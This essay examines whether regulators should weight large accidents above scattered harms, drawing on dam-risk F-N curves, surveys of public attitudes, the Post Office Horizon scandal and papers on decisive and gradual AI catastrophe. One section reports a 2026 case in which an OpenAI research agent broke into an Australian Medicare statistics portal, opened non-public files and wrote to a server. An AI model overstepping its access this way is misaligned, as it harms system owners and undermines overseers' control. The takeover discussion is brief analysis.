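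Plotting each failure mode as a separate point is the weakest check, because engineers could bring any failure mode below the limit by dividing it into enough narrower ones. Unlike the total, the F-N curve shows how the deaths are distributed. In a Bureau of Reclamation example, one failure mode could kill either 34 or 225 people. The chart showed it as a single point at a weighted average of 43, while the F-N curve showed the 225 deaths. The dam's risk was too high by both methods.

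### How the American record compares

In *F-N Curves for Public Safety Risks Associated with Dam Failures*, McCann and Lundqvist (2022) estimated an F-N curve for the United States from an updated database of fatal dam failures. They gave it 5–95% confidence intervals and suggested that it could serve as a baseline for future guidelines. According to McCann, the last curve published before theirs may have been one the engineer Robert Whitman presented in a lecture decades earlier.

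A national curve covers many dams, so it can't be compared directly with a limit for one dam. If 3,800 dams each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a fatal failure a year, they would produce the 0.38 fatal failures a year in the Stanford data. The country has many more dams than that, but most endanger few people or none.

The evidence is much weaker for the largest accidents. In the 167-year record, only the Johnstown flood of 1889 killed more than 1,000 people. If each dam had a one-in-a-million chance of such a failure per year, about 6,000 dams would produce an average of one over that period. But with a single event, the 5–95% range for the number of dams runs from about 300 to 28,000. The record therefore can't show whether dams that could kill thousands meet the guideline.

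Two studies from the 1980s put the failure rate of American dams at 1.4 and 2.6 per 10,000 years of a dam's operation. The Bureau of Reclamation had lost one dam, Teton in 1976, in about 10,300 such years. It chose its 1-in-10,000 guideline partly to improve on these rates. Studies from 1998 found a rate of about 0.8 per 10,000 for dams that had survived their first five years. But *Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States* (2023) found that the failure rate of earthfill dams rises again after 50 years.

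### What owners do when a dam is above the line

No American agency closes a dam simply because its estimated risk exceeds the guideline. But the Bureau of Reclamation's staff gradually came to treat the guideline as an absolute test, and set priorities by sorting risk estimates in a spreadsheet. In 2011 the bureau responded by requiring a written argument for each decision and introducing five priority ratings. A rating of immediate priority usually requires direct evidence that a failure could be developing.

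While the bureau plans permanent repairs, it can update evacuation plans, monitor the dam more closely or lower the reservoir. It notes that these interim measures may be less urgent for an unlikely failure that would kill many people than for a likely failure. If two dams have the same annualized life loss, this favours taking interim measures first at the one whose failure would kill fewer people.

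FERC wants owners to bring risks down to the line regardless of cost, except in extraordinary circumstances. Reducing the three-mode dam's annualized life loss from 0.0018 to 0.0008 would save an average of one life every 1,000 years. At the $9.2 million per life that the US Department of Transportation used in 2014, that is worth about $9,200 a year, not counting property. Meeting the line can therefore require far more spending than that price per life would justify. FERC's reason is equity, meaning that nobody should have to bear more than a certain risk. This reason applies to small accidents as well as large ones, so it doesn't give large ones extra weight.

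The guidelines give extra weight to accidents that kill many mainly through ALARP, the requirement to reduce risks already below the tolerable limit until they are as low as reasonably practicable. FERC lists failures that could kill more than 100 people among the societal concerns that owners must consider. Where societal concerns are high, it normally expects the risk to be no more than one-hundredth of that limit. The Bureau of Reclamation also expects more improvements, where practicable, as the possible death toll rises, but gives no formula.

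Limits based on deaths also miss other kinds of harm. In 2017, damage to the spillway at Oroville Dam in California forced more than 180,000 people to evacuate and cost over $1 billion to repair, although the dam held. The bureau now assesses such incidents too, but sets no numerical limit for them.

### Dams that could fail together

The Bureau of Reclamation judges each facility separately. It counts a main dam and the dikes around the same reservoir as one facility, but it does not add up the risks from dams on two branches of a river, even if a city stands where the branches meet.

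Suppose each branch has a dam whose failure could kill 500 people in a different part of the city, with an expected frequency of 1.5 failures per million years. Each dam is below its limit of 2. If the dams fail only when an earthquake breaks both, the city faces 1,000 deaths at a frequency of 1.5 per million years, which is above the limit of 1 for a single dam that could kill that many people. Neither dam's chart would show this. A limit on each copy in fleet B would likewise not account for the common failure.

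The bureau's 2019 guidance allows engineers to count indirect consequences they can identify and estimate, such as the loss of another key facility when a dam fails. That could cover one dam's flood destroying another dam downstream, but not two dams that fail separately in the same earthquake. The bureau also considers the total risk of all its dams when it adds or alters one, and prefers changes that do not noticeably increase that total. But total expected deaths are the same whether the dams would fail together or years apart.

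## Why critics count a death the same in any accident

Critics of giving large accidents extra weight would accept a total that ignores timing. If two dams would kill 1,000 people between them, these critics would not care whether the dams fail in one earthquake or in different decades, because each of the 1,000 loses a life either way. They care about how many people die on average, and a regulator who gives large accidents extra weight will sometimes let more people die.

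A regulator might have money for either a road programme or a plant programme, but not both. The road programme would prevent 20 deaths over ten years, each in a separate crash. The plant programme would remove a 1% chance of an accident that kills 500, so it would save five lives on average. If the regulator counts every death the same, it chooses the roads. If it weights each accident by the square of its deaths, as a criterion line of slope 2 does, the roads score 20 and the plant scores 0.01 × 500², or 2,500. It then chooses the plant, and on average 15 more people die than if it had chosen the roads.

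Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, describes several researchers who object to giving deaths extra weight when they happen together. Zeckhauser and Viscusi wanted agencies to judge safety spending by the lives it saves. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought officials were morally obliged to save as many lives as possible. Others find the extra weight morally repugnant, because it seems to value a life more if other people die at the same time.

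### What the people at risk would choose

The people at risk may not want simultaneous deaths to get extra weight either. Linnerooth-Buyer adapts an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser about equally effective medicines. One, like fleet A, gives each patient a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Another, like fleet B, has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone who takes it. A third is probably harmless, but has a 10% chance of being a poison that kills one patient in a hundred. Each patient's risk of dying is 1 in 1,000 in every case, so someone who cares only about surviving would pay the same to avoid any of the medicines. Rheinberger and Treich point out that standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies expected deaths by a price per life, so it adds no premium for avoiding the medicine that might kill everyone.

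The economist John Harsanyi gave this neutrality a theoretical basis in 1955. He proposed that a planner should maximise the sum of everyone's utility, as people would if they had to choose without knowing who they would be. Rheinberger and Treich apply this to two people whose lives depend on a coin toss. With a shared fate, both live on heads and both die on tails. With a lottery, one dies on heads and the other on tails. With a fixed victim, the same person dies either way. If a life has a utility of 1 and a death 0, the expected total is 1 in each case, so Harsanyi's planner has no preference among them.

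A planner can reject the fixed victim as unfair and still be neutral about catastrophe, by giving priority to whoever has the worst prospects. But to rank the lottery above the shared fate, the planner has to judge the whole pattern of lives and deaths rather than adding up a separate value for each person. Rheinberger and Treich describe two drawbacks to this. The welfare of people whom a policy doesn't affect can change the planner's verdict on it, and the planner may reject an option that everyone at risk would prefer.

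The second drawback can be large. Suppose engineers make fleet B a hundred times safer, so that its common failure kills all 1,000 patients once in 100,000 years. Each patient's chance of dying is now 1 in 100,000 a year, against 1 in 1,000 in fleet A, and every patient would choose fleet B. But a planner who squares the deaths in each accident scores fleet B at 10 a year and fleet A at 1, and so would put the patients in fleet A, where a hundred times as many die on average. With an exponent of 1.2, fleet B's score is 0.04 and the planner agrees with the patients, so the objection is much stronger against steep weights than mild ones.

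### Why criterion lines give inconsistent verdicts

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, made a different objection, which applies to criterion lines of any slope. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the proof. It scores a system by dividing the height of its F-N curve by the limit at each number of deaths, and taking the largest result:

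v = max over n of F(n) / C(n)

Here F(n) is the height of the curve at n deaths, and C(n) is the limit at that point. A system with a score of 1 just meets the limit, and one with a higher score fails. Evans and Verlander argue that if two systems each just meet their limits, the pair should just meet the sum of those limits.

Suppose the limit for each system is 1/n. System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people, and scores 0.1 × 10 = 1. System 2 has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100, and also scores 1. The limit for the pair is 2/n.

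| Deaths | System 1, accidents a year | System 2, accidents a year | Both | Limit for the pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 100 or more | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The pair scores 0.55, as if it used little more than half of the risk it may impose, although neither system has changed. The score depends only on the worst point of the curve, and the two systems have their worst points in different places. At 10 deaths, system 1 uses its whole limit and system 2 uses a tenth of its own, so the average is 55%. At 100 deaths, system 2 uses its whole limit and system 1 uses none, so the average is 50%.

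An operator could exploit this. If both systems had accidents 50% more often, each would score 1.5 and fail, but together they would score 0.825 and pass. Keeping the original limit of 1/n for the pair does not solve the problem, because the pair would then score 1.1, only 10% more than either system alone, even though it kills twice as many people on average.

Evans and Verlander call this a minimax rule because using it to choose between systems means picking the one whose worst point is lowest. They recommend minimising expected disutility instead, which means multiplying the frequency of each accident by a measure of how bad it is, then adding the results. Two systems that each use their whole allowance then use exactly the combined allowance together. If every death counts the same, each system in the example causes one expected death a year and the pair causes two, so the pair just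 meets a limit of two.

A regulator can consistently give large accidents extra weight by adding up weighted harms. If deaths are squared, for example, system 1 contributes 10 a year, system 2 contributes 100, and the pair contributes 110. The proof is therefore an argument against criterion lines, including neutral ones of slope 1, but not against extra weight. The objection about lives saved would remain. The method also requires a probability for every size of accident, and Rheinberger and Treich cite Bedford's argument that past frequencies are a poor substitute for these probabilities when accidents are large and rare.

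### When equal risks make large accidents more likely

Keeney found that avoiding large accidents conflicts with sharing risk equally. This follows from a theorem in *Equity and Public Risk* about people who judge risks by a utility function over the number of deaths. If they always prefer to share risk more equally, they must be risk prone, which means that when two distributions of deaths have the same average, they prefer the more spread-out one.

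Linnerooth-Buyer explains why with a group of 1,000 people. If two of them each have a 50% chance of dying and the rest are safe, the average is one death and the maximum is two. If each of the 1,000 people instead has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, the average is still one death, but there is about an 8% chance that three or more die.

For two people the proof is short. Let their chances of dying be p and q, where p is larger. If the risks are independent, the chance that both die is pq. Moving an amount of risk δ from the first person to the second changes this to

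(p − δ)(q + δ) = pq + δ(p − q − δ)

The chance that both people die is now larger than pq, as long as the first person's risk stays at least as high as the second's. The expected number of deaths is the same.

The proof multiplies p by q, which is correct only if the risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* gives an example in which they may not stay independent. Two people start with independent risks of 50% and 25%, and a transfer leaves each with 37.5%. The effect on the death toll depends on how their risks are related after the transfer.

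| Situation | Correlation | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 0 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Equal and independent | 0 | 39.1% | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| Equal, slight negative correlation | −0.07 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Equal, never die together | −0.6 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Equal, always die together | 1 | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich prove that sharing the risk makes the situation more catastrophic whenever it raises the correlation. If the correlation falls far enough, a regulator can have both more equality and less risk of a large accident. With more than two people, the correlations between pairs do not fully describe how the risks are related, so the general results need further assumptions.

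Fleets A and B differ only in correlation, so a company can choose fleet A without making anyone's risk less equal. Taken literally, Keeney's theorem still implies that people who judge only by the number of deaths and always prefer sharing risk equally must prefer fleet B. They can avoid this conclusion by valuing fairness for its own sake instead of trying to derive it from death tolls.

The conflict would be real for a company that tried every update on the same ten patients before giving it to the rest. Testing this way would make a large accident less likely, but those ten would bear more of the risk. Choosing a different ten each time would share the risk more equally.

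### How defenders of catastrophe aversion reply

Linnerooth-Buyer thinks people can dislike large accidents without valuing lives more when many die together. They may object to collective risks, in which one event decides everyone's fate and no individual has much control. Expected utility theory leaves out this objection because it applies only to outcomes, not to how they come about. But she doubts that the theory is a good standard of rationality, since many people continue to violate it after being told they are doing so.

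Her distinction helps explain why a driver might fear a plane crash more than a car crash. It gives less reason to treat the two fleets differently, because a patient has no more control over an error by one copy than over a fault in all of them.

She also rejects the claim that a government is responsible for the deaths that result when it doesn't start with the lives that cost least to save. Almost any spending could have saved lives elsewhere, and nobody expects a society to spend money only on living longer. This is a good answer to people who would judge all public spending by lives saved, but a weaker defence of how a regulator divides a safety budget, since that budget exists to prevent harm.

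American courts have disagreed about whether a very unlikely disaster deserves special treatment. New York City banned large road shipments of radioactive material in 1976, and the federal Department of Transportation later overrode the ban. One study estimated that the worst credible accident would eventually cause 1,800 cancer deaths, with a probability of about one in a million. A district judge sided with the city, reasoning that some consequences are grave enough to matter however unlikely they are. An appeals court reversed his decision. The judge had also criticised the estimates for neglecting sabotage and human error, and someone who opposes giving disasters extra weight could agree with that criticism.

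Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, object that maximising expected utility limits how much a society may sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe. For example, if a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying everything of value, removing that chance is worth at most a thousandth of total utility. The limit falls in proportion to the probability. Critics who count a death the same in any accident can accept this limit, because a society that gave up more would lose more for certain than it could expect to save.

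Another approach is to treat outcomes worse than some threshold as a special category, called catastrophes. Stefánsson cites a proof by the philosopher Martin Peterson that aversion to catastrophes in this sense violates principles less demanding than expected utility theory. However, Stefánsson suggests that a different decision rule might be rational if catastrophes are discontinuous with ordinary losses. Some people, for instance, would not accept any added risk of human extinction in return for a 0.1% rise in global GDP. But people do risk their own deaths for small gains, such as by crossing a road to pick up a $10 bill. Even if the argument works for extinction, it gives little reason to treat 1,000 deaths in one accident differently from 1,000 in separate accidents.

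Defenders can also appeal to what the public wants. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, a reply to Keeney, reported that most respondents were averse to catastrophe.

### Counting the additional damage instead

Many examples that seem to support a special weight for deaths that occur together depend on what happens after the deaths. In Schelling's example, a family of four must fly, and one of the four available planes is defective. If each person takes a different plane, one of them certainly dies and the other three mourn. If they all take the same plane, there is a 75% chance that all four live and a 25% chance that all four die. The expected number of deaths is one either way. A regulator who measured the harm of an accident by the square of its deaths would score flying together at 0.25 × 4² = 4 and flying separately at 1. The regulator would therefore have them fly separately,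 even though this guarantees that three of them are bereaved.

Stefánsson describes a remote village with two doctors and little prospect of attracting others. One policy will kill exactly one doctor. A second has a 50% chance of killing both and otherwise kills neither. The expected number of deaths among the doctors is again one either way, but if both die, the village has no medical care. If that would cause four further deaths, the second policy's expected death toll is 0.5 × (2 + 4) = 3, compared with 1 for the first. Anyone who counts all the deaths equally will therefore choose the first policy.

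The family does better with a shared fate and the village does worse, so no single weight on the number of deaths is right for both. This leads to the third view, that every death counts the same but an accident's toll should include all the harm it causes. If a thousand casualties in an hour would overwhelm the hospitals, analysts should estimate the extra deaths that would result and add them to the toll. They should add nothing when simultaneity would do no additional damage. The size of the addition has to be estimated from evidence, and it may differ between a medical fleet and a fleet of trading agents.

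In *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineering consultant Høj recommends estimating these indirect consequences instead of using a steep line to represent them. Høj values a life at 7 million Swiss francs and calculates how much extra damage a steep line implies.

| Deaths in one accident | Value of the lives lost (francs) | Additional damage implied by slope 2 | Additional damage implied by slope 3 |
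|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 million | 630 million | 7 billion |
| 100 | 700 million | 69 billion | 7 trillion |
| 1,000 | 7 billion | 7 trillion | 7,000 trillion |

By Høj's figures, the world produces less than 100 trillion francs' worth of goods and services a year. An exponent of 3 would imply that an accident with 1,000 deaths destroys at least 70 years of global output. An exponent of 1.2 implies about 1 billion francs of additional damage for 100 deaths and 21 billion for 1,000, which is more believable. But any fixed exponent assigns the same additional damage to every accident with a given number of deaths, whether it happens beside a large hospital or in a village that has just lost its doctors.

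A regulator who estimates the additional damage and then also applies a steep line may count that damage twice. Suppose an accident kills 100 people immediately, and 50 more die because the hospitals are full. The regulator could record 150 deaths, or record 100 and raise it to the power of 1.088, which also gives 150. Doing both means raising 150 to the power of 1.088, which gives about 233, or 83 more deaths than the accident caused. With an exponent of 2, the accident would count as 22,500 deaths.

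Even after a full count of the harm, someone could defend a steep line by arguing that deaths are worse when they coincide, even if nothing else differs. They could also argue that the estimates have left out some damage. In that case the slope is a safety margin, and the regulator should reduce it as the estimates improve.

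## Why spread-out AI harms may be worse

Spread-out harm may do more total damage than a disaster everyone notices on the first day, because it can continue for longer if nobody recognises it as a single problem. People who hold this view can still count every death equally, since they expect the spread-out harm to cause more deaths.

If a fault harms people at a steady rate, the total is

H = h × T

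where h is the number of people harmed per day and T is the number of days until someone corrects the fault. T includes the time it takes to notice the harm, to trace it to the system, and to make whoever is responsible act.

Suppose a fault in one fleet harms 1,000 people in an hour, and the operator halts the fleet the same day. A fault in another fleet harms one person every two days. If nobody corrects the second fault within about five and a half years, it will harm more people than the first.

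| Time until correction | People harmed by the scattered fault | Compared with 1,000 in one event |
|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 28 | 3% |
| 1 year | 183 | 18% |
| 2,000 days | 1,000 | Equal |
| 16 years | 2,922 | 2.9 times |

T may be long partly for statistical reasons. Suppose hospitals already see about 100 cases of some injury a month, with a standard deviation of 10, and an AI fault adds x more. An analyst who sees only the totals might wait until the excess is twice the standard deviation. After n months the excess is xn and the standard deviation is 10√n, so the wait is (20/x)² months, by which time the fault has injured 400/x people. A fault that injures 10 people a month is noticed after 4 months and 40 injuries, while one that injures 5 a month is noticed after 16 months and 80 injuries. Halving the rate of harm doubles the number of people injured before anyone notices. This assumes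 that nobody can recognise the cause from a single case, since a doctor who traced the first injury to the AI would end the harm much sooner.

Spread-out harm can also fall outside limits on large accidents, as fleet A falls outside HSE's 2001 limit. Laws that count only the harm from a single incident have the same gap. People also get used to a steady toll, as they do with road deaths.

### The Post Office Horizon case

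Britain's Post Office is a real example, although it involved accounting software and not AI. From 1999, its branches used Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu that sometimes showed money missing when none was. The postmasters who ran the branches were contractually liable for such losses, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for dishonesty. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the Post Office maintained in every case that the loss was real and the data wholly reliable.

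The Independent dates the wrongful convictions from 1999 to 2015. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports the inquiry's finding that the Post Office prosecuted about 1,000 people and that all but 50 to 60 were convicted. Over 16 years, that is slightly more than one prosecution a week. Each court considered one postmaster and one branch's accounts, and theft was a plausible explanation. If Horizon had shown false losses in 1,000 branches on the same morning, few people would have believed that 1,000 postmasters had all stolen money overnight.

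Every branch depended on the same faulty system, Horizon, as in fleet B, but the failures came one at a time, as in fleet A. Comparing the number of prosecutions before and after Horizon's introduction might have revealed the common cause. A witness statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) describes lawyers sorting past cases to make that kind of comparison. The Post Office brought the prosecutions itself, so it could have counted them much earlier.

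In December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon was unreliable, according to the newsletter Go Figure Weekly. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, as the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry recounts, and hundreds more followed. By then, some people had lived with a wrongful conviction for about twenty years. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation in 2025, and The Postal Museum's *Post Office Horizon Scandal* notes that the inquiry linked at least 13 suicides to the scandal.

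If the Post Office had accepted after two years that Horizon was at fault, the same rate of prosecution would have produced about 125 cases instead of 1,000. But the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, quoted by the research group the Post Office Project, was satisfied that a number of employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors. The organisation nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Better statistics alone would not have stopped the prosecutions, because the postmasters also needed a way to find each other and force the Post Office to answer.

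### Two arguments about gradual AI catastrophe

Some researchers worry that scattered AI harms could together damage a whole society. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. In the decisive case, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up.

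Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. In her scenario, AI-generated propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of jobs. People took the first security breaches for isolated incidents and saw the pattern only later. Kasirzadeh thinks that regulators could miss such a build-up because some study social harms and others study catastrophes. She proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

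However, her scenario ends with an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents at once. The scattered harms are so dangerous largely because they leave society unable to cope with that attack, so someone who thinks large accidents are worse than scattered harms could accept her entire scenario.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that could happen without a final shock. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on people. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so firms need people as workers and customers. States need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much damage it can do.

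AI could remove this dependence step by step. Firms that replace people with cheaper AI outcompete firms that don't, and workers stop training for jobs they expect to lose. As wages fall, people's spending has less influence on what the economy produces. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that have grown rich from AI can then spend money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. GDP might grow throughout, so the usual statistics would not show the harm. In the formula, T would have no end, because people would eventually lose the power to correct the problem.

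*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 classification, also treats gradual loss of control as having no single defining event. It therefore recommends managing much of the risk after deployment, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure people's basic needs are met.

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the economic step. If wages disappeared, owners of capital would still receive income from it, and governments could tax what AIs earned. The essay therefore predicts that power will concentrate among a few people rather than pass out of human control altogether, unless the AIs are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their users don't share. That would still leave most people without power, so the objection offers them only limited reassurance.

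The essay's other main objection is that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, possibly with the help of AI, whereas a sudden takeover may not. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a related criticism of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group, that harms in their scenarios reinforce one another but hardly anyone fights back. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist, which might slow or reverse the trend.

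Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that anyone who refuses to rely on AI will lose out to competitors who rely on it, and that people will have less and less economic and political power to resist. The disagreement is over whether people would use the additional time before they lost the power to act. The Post Office did not use the 16 years it had. But postmasters were a small group facing a powerful organisation, whereas gradual disempowerment would eventually affect almost everyone, including many people who are powerful now.

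### Do large events prompt reform?

The case against spread-out harm is stronger if disasters make governments act and steady harm doesn't. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied this using the idea of a focusing event. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), he meant a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group, or shows that such harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time. A scattered harm like Horizon's lacks most of these features.

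Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field. Some also change the law. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. There is also some evidence that concentration matters. Mowl, in a course paper, summarises the political scientist John Kingdon's finding that crises influence transport policy more than health policy, partly because the effects of transport crises are more concentrated.

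But many disasters lead to little change. Birkland contrasts the oil spill with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which had less visible effects and led to less concrete results. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings in the United States attract much attention but seldom change policy, because opposing groups use each one to promote their own explanation. Reform can also prepare a country for the wrong disaster. Birkland (2009) observes that the United States rebuilt much of its emergency management after the September 11 attacks and then appeared unable to cope with Hurricane Katrina.

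The broadest test, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), compared natural disasters in 85 countries in 2007–2011 with later changes in those countries' policies for reducing disaster risk. Neither the number nor the severity of disasters was associated with better policy. Chile and Japan both had far more disaster deaths than usual, but Chile reported a large improvement in policy and Japan almost none. Governments graded their own progress, and the study covered only a few years, so it could have missed slower reforms.

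The argument depends on comparing the same number of deaths in one event and in many, and none of these studies does that. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that opportunities for reform come from repeated experience of a problem and seldom from a single event. If so, scattered harms could also prompt reform, as long as someone connects them.

### The Medicare portal breach

A 2026 case shows how long a small AI incident can go unnoticed. An OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It opened non-public files and wrote files to a server, but investigators have found no evidence that it saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament.

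| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a public inbox | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 89 |

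OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, the company began that review partly because of the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had disclosed that attack before the end of July, so the large incident came to light within weeks and helped expose the smaller, earlier one.

The argument about detection predicts this, but the incidents differed in more than size. Hugging Face was a technology company under attack, while the Medicare agent read files on a statistics site without causing obvious damage. The breach also wasn't a long series of harms, so it gives a value for T but not for H. Nobody can tell from one case how often small incidents go unnoticed, or whether they usually take longer to find than large ones.

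For nearly a month of the delay, OpenAI had recorded the breach but had not told the agency. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that this took "way too long". Once the breach was public, the government set up a taskforce and gained a new argument for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027. A small incident can evidently prompt a political response if people hear about it.

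### The same harm, once people notice it

A test of whether spreading out harm makes it worse in itself has to keep the total harm the same. Suppose the Post Office had wrongly prosecuted the same 1,000 postmasters either in one month or over 16 years, and that in both cases everyone knew about each prosecution and each victim waited equally long for redress. Each postmaster would have lost as much either way. Any difference in the effects on families or on trust in the courts would be additional harm.

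When people notice scattered harm, the total will often be smaller, because the operator can fix the fault between failures. Giving scattered deaths extra weight would therefore be the wrong remedy. A regulator that counted each one as 1.5 deaths would prevent eight separate deaths (a score of 12) rather than ten deaths in one accident, and two more people would die. Requiring operators to search their records for related failures and tell the people affected would shorten T without causing those extra deaths.

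## Do people want large accidents to count for more?

Regulators often justify giving large accidents extra weight by saying the public wants it. TU Delft gives public aversion to large accidents as the motive for the steep Dutch line, and the Bureau of Reclamation once cited it to justify the slope of its dam guideline. *The Economics of Catastrophes* (Zeckhauser, 1996) uses the term "catastrophe mentality" for people's tendency to count large concentrated losses for more than dispersed ones.

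Most people do not give large accidents extra weight when researchers ask them about trade-offs, such as whether a regulator should prevent a plane crash if that means letting more people die on the roads. People pay more attention to a plane crash than to the steady toll on the roads, but that doesn't show which deaths they would want a regulator to prevent.

### The 1984 experiments

The psychologists Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) tested the claim in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*. As Rheinberger and Treich recount, they asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to prevent the single deaths, which was also the choice that saved more lives. A student who squared the deaths in each accident, as a line of slope 2 does, would have chosen to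 prevent the large accidents unless the alternative saved 300 times as many lives. (Rheinberger and Treich's short summary can also be read as saying that preventing the large accidents would have saved more lives. If so, the students' preference was stronger still.)

The result shows that most of the students would not accept more deaths to avoid a large accident. They didn't necessarily think scattered deaths were worse, because anyone who only counted lives would have made the same choice.

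These students knew how many people each accident would kill. When the researchers made the death tolls uncertain, support for preventing the large accident rose from below 30% to about 43%, still a minority. Some of the fear of large accidents may therefore come from not knowing how many people they will kill.

The same researchers thought that people also judge an accident by what they learn from it about the future. They asked 21 people to rate ten accidents. Ratings of the grief an accident caused mostly followed the number of deaths. Ratings of how much it would worry people, and how much effort should go into investigating it, depended more on what it revealed about the risk of further accidents. People learn little from a bus skidding on an icy road, because everyone knows that this happens, but a minor reactor accident may reveal that engineers have misjudged the safety of every similar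 plant.

Twenty-one raters is a small sample, but the history of nuclear power fits the idea. According to Zeckhauser, the radiation released at Three Mile Island was not enough to cause even one expected case of cancer, yet the accident did much to condemn the American nuclear industry for at least a couple of decades. Coal power was far more harmful to health, but its deaths were dispersed and hard to trace. Zeckhauser blames the catastrophe mentality, but Three Mile Island involved no concentrated loss of life for people to overcount, so it is a better example of an accident as a signal. Raising the death toll to a power could not have predicted the reaction, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

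Slovic and his colleagues concluded that analysts should estimate what an accident would lead to instead of using formulas based only on the number of deaths. On this view, one death caused by a medical AI agent could alarm people more than a bus crash that killed thirty, if the death revealed a flaw that every copy of the agent shared.

### Nineteen results compared

Rheinberger and Treich collected 19 results from 16 studies of choices about risks to other people's lives. They classify 13 as showing catastrophe acceptance, the preference for a more variable death toll. Three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed.

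Many of the studies offered a choice between a fixed number of deaths and a gamble with the same average. Fischhoff (1983) varied the number of deaths from 100 to 100,000, and at least 70% of respondents chose the gamble every time. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), whose reply to Keeney found most people averse, asked about a group of 100 people. Society could sacrifice one of them to save the other 99, or let each face an independent 1-in-100 risk. The average is one death either way, but with the shared risk there is a 26% chance that two or more die. Of 118 respondents, 100 approved of the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 respondents preferred the shared risk.

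Choices like these also involve fairness. In another of Keller and Sarin's questions, a health officer has a limited supply of serum for 100 islanders threatened by a fatal disease. If everyone gets the same dose, each islander has a 10% chance of dying. If the 50 northerners get all of it, their risk falls to 5% and the 50 southerners' risk stays at 15%. Ten people die on average in both cases, but 52 of the 53 respondents chose equal doses.

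Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance because equal doses make the death toll more variable. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 without, a difference hardly anyone would notice. Respondents also thought the option they preferred was fairer, which is a more likely explanation for their choice.

Questions about the size and frequency of accidents are closer to the choice a regulator faces. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, gave lay people and hazard experts two tasks involving between 1 and 100 deaths, and neither group was averse to large accidents. In a road safety experiment, where people chose between combinations of accident frequency and deaths, he estimated an exponent of 0.84 on the number of deaths. With that exponent, an accident with six deaths would count as about 4.5 separate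 deaths, whereas squaring the number of deaths would make it count as 36.

Rheinberger's respondents also said the authorities should be accountable for many small accidents, but they attributed rare large ones to chance. HSE had assumed roughly the reverse, that people would hold the authorities more responsible for a rare large accident than for many small ones.

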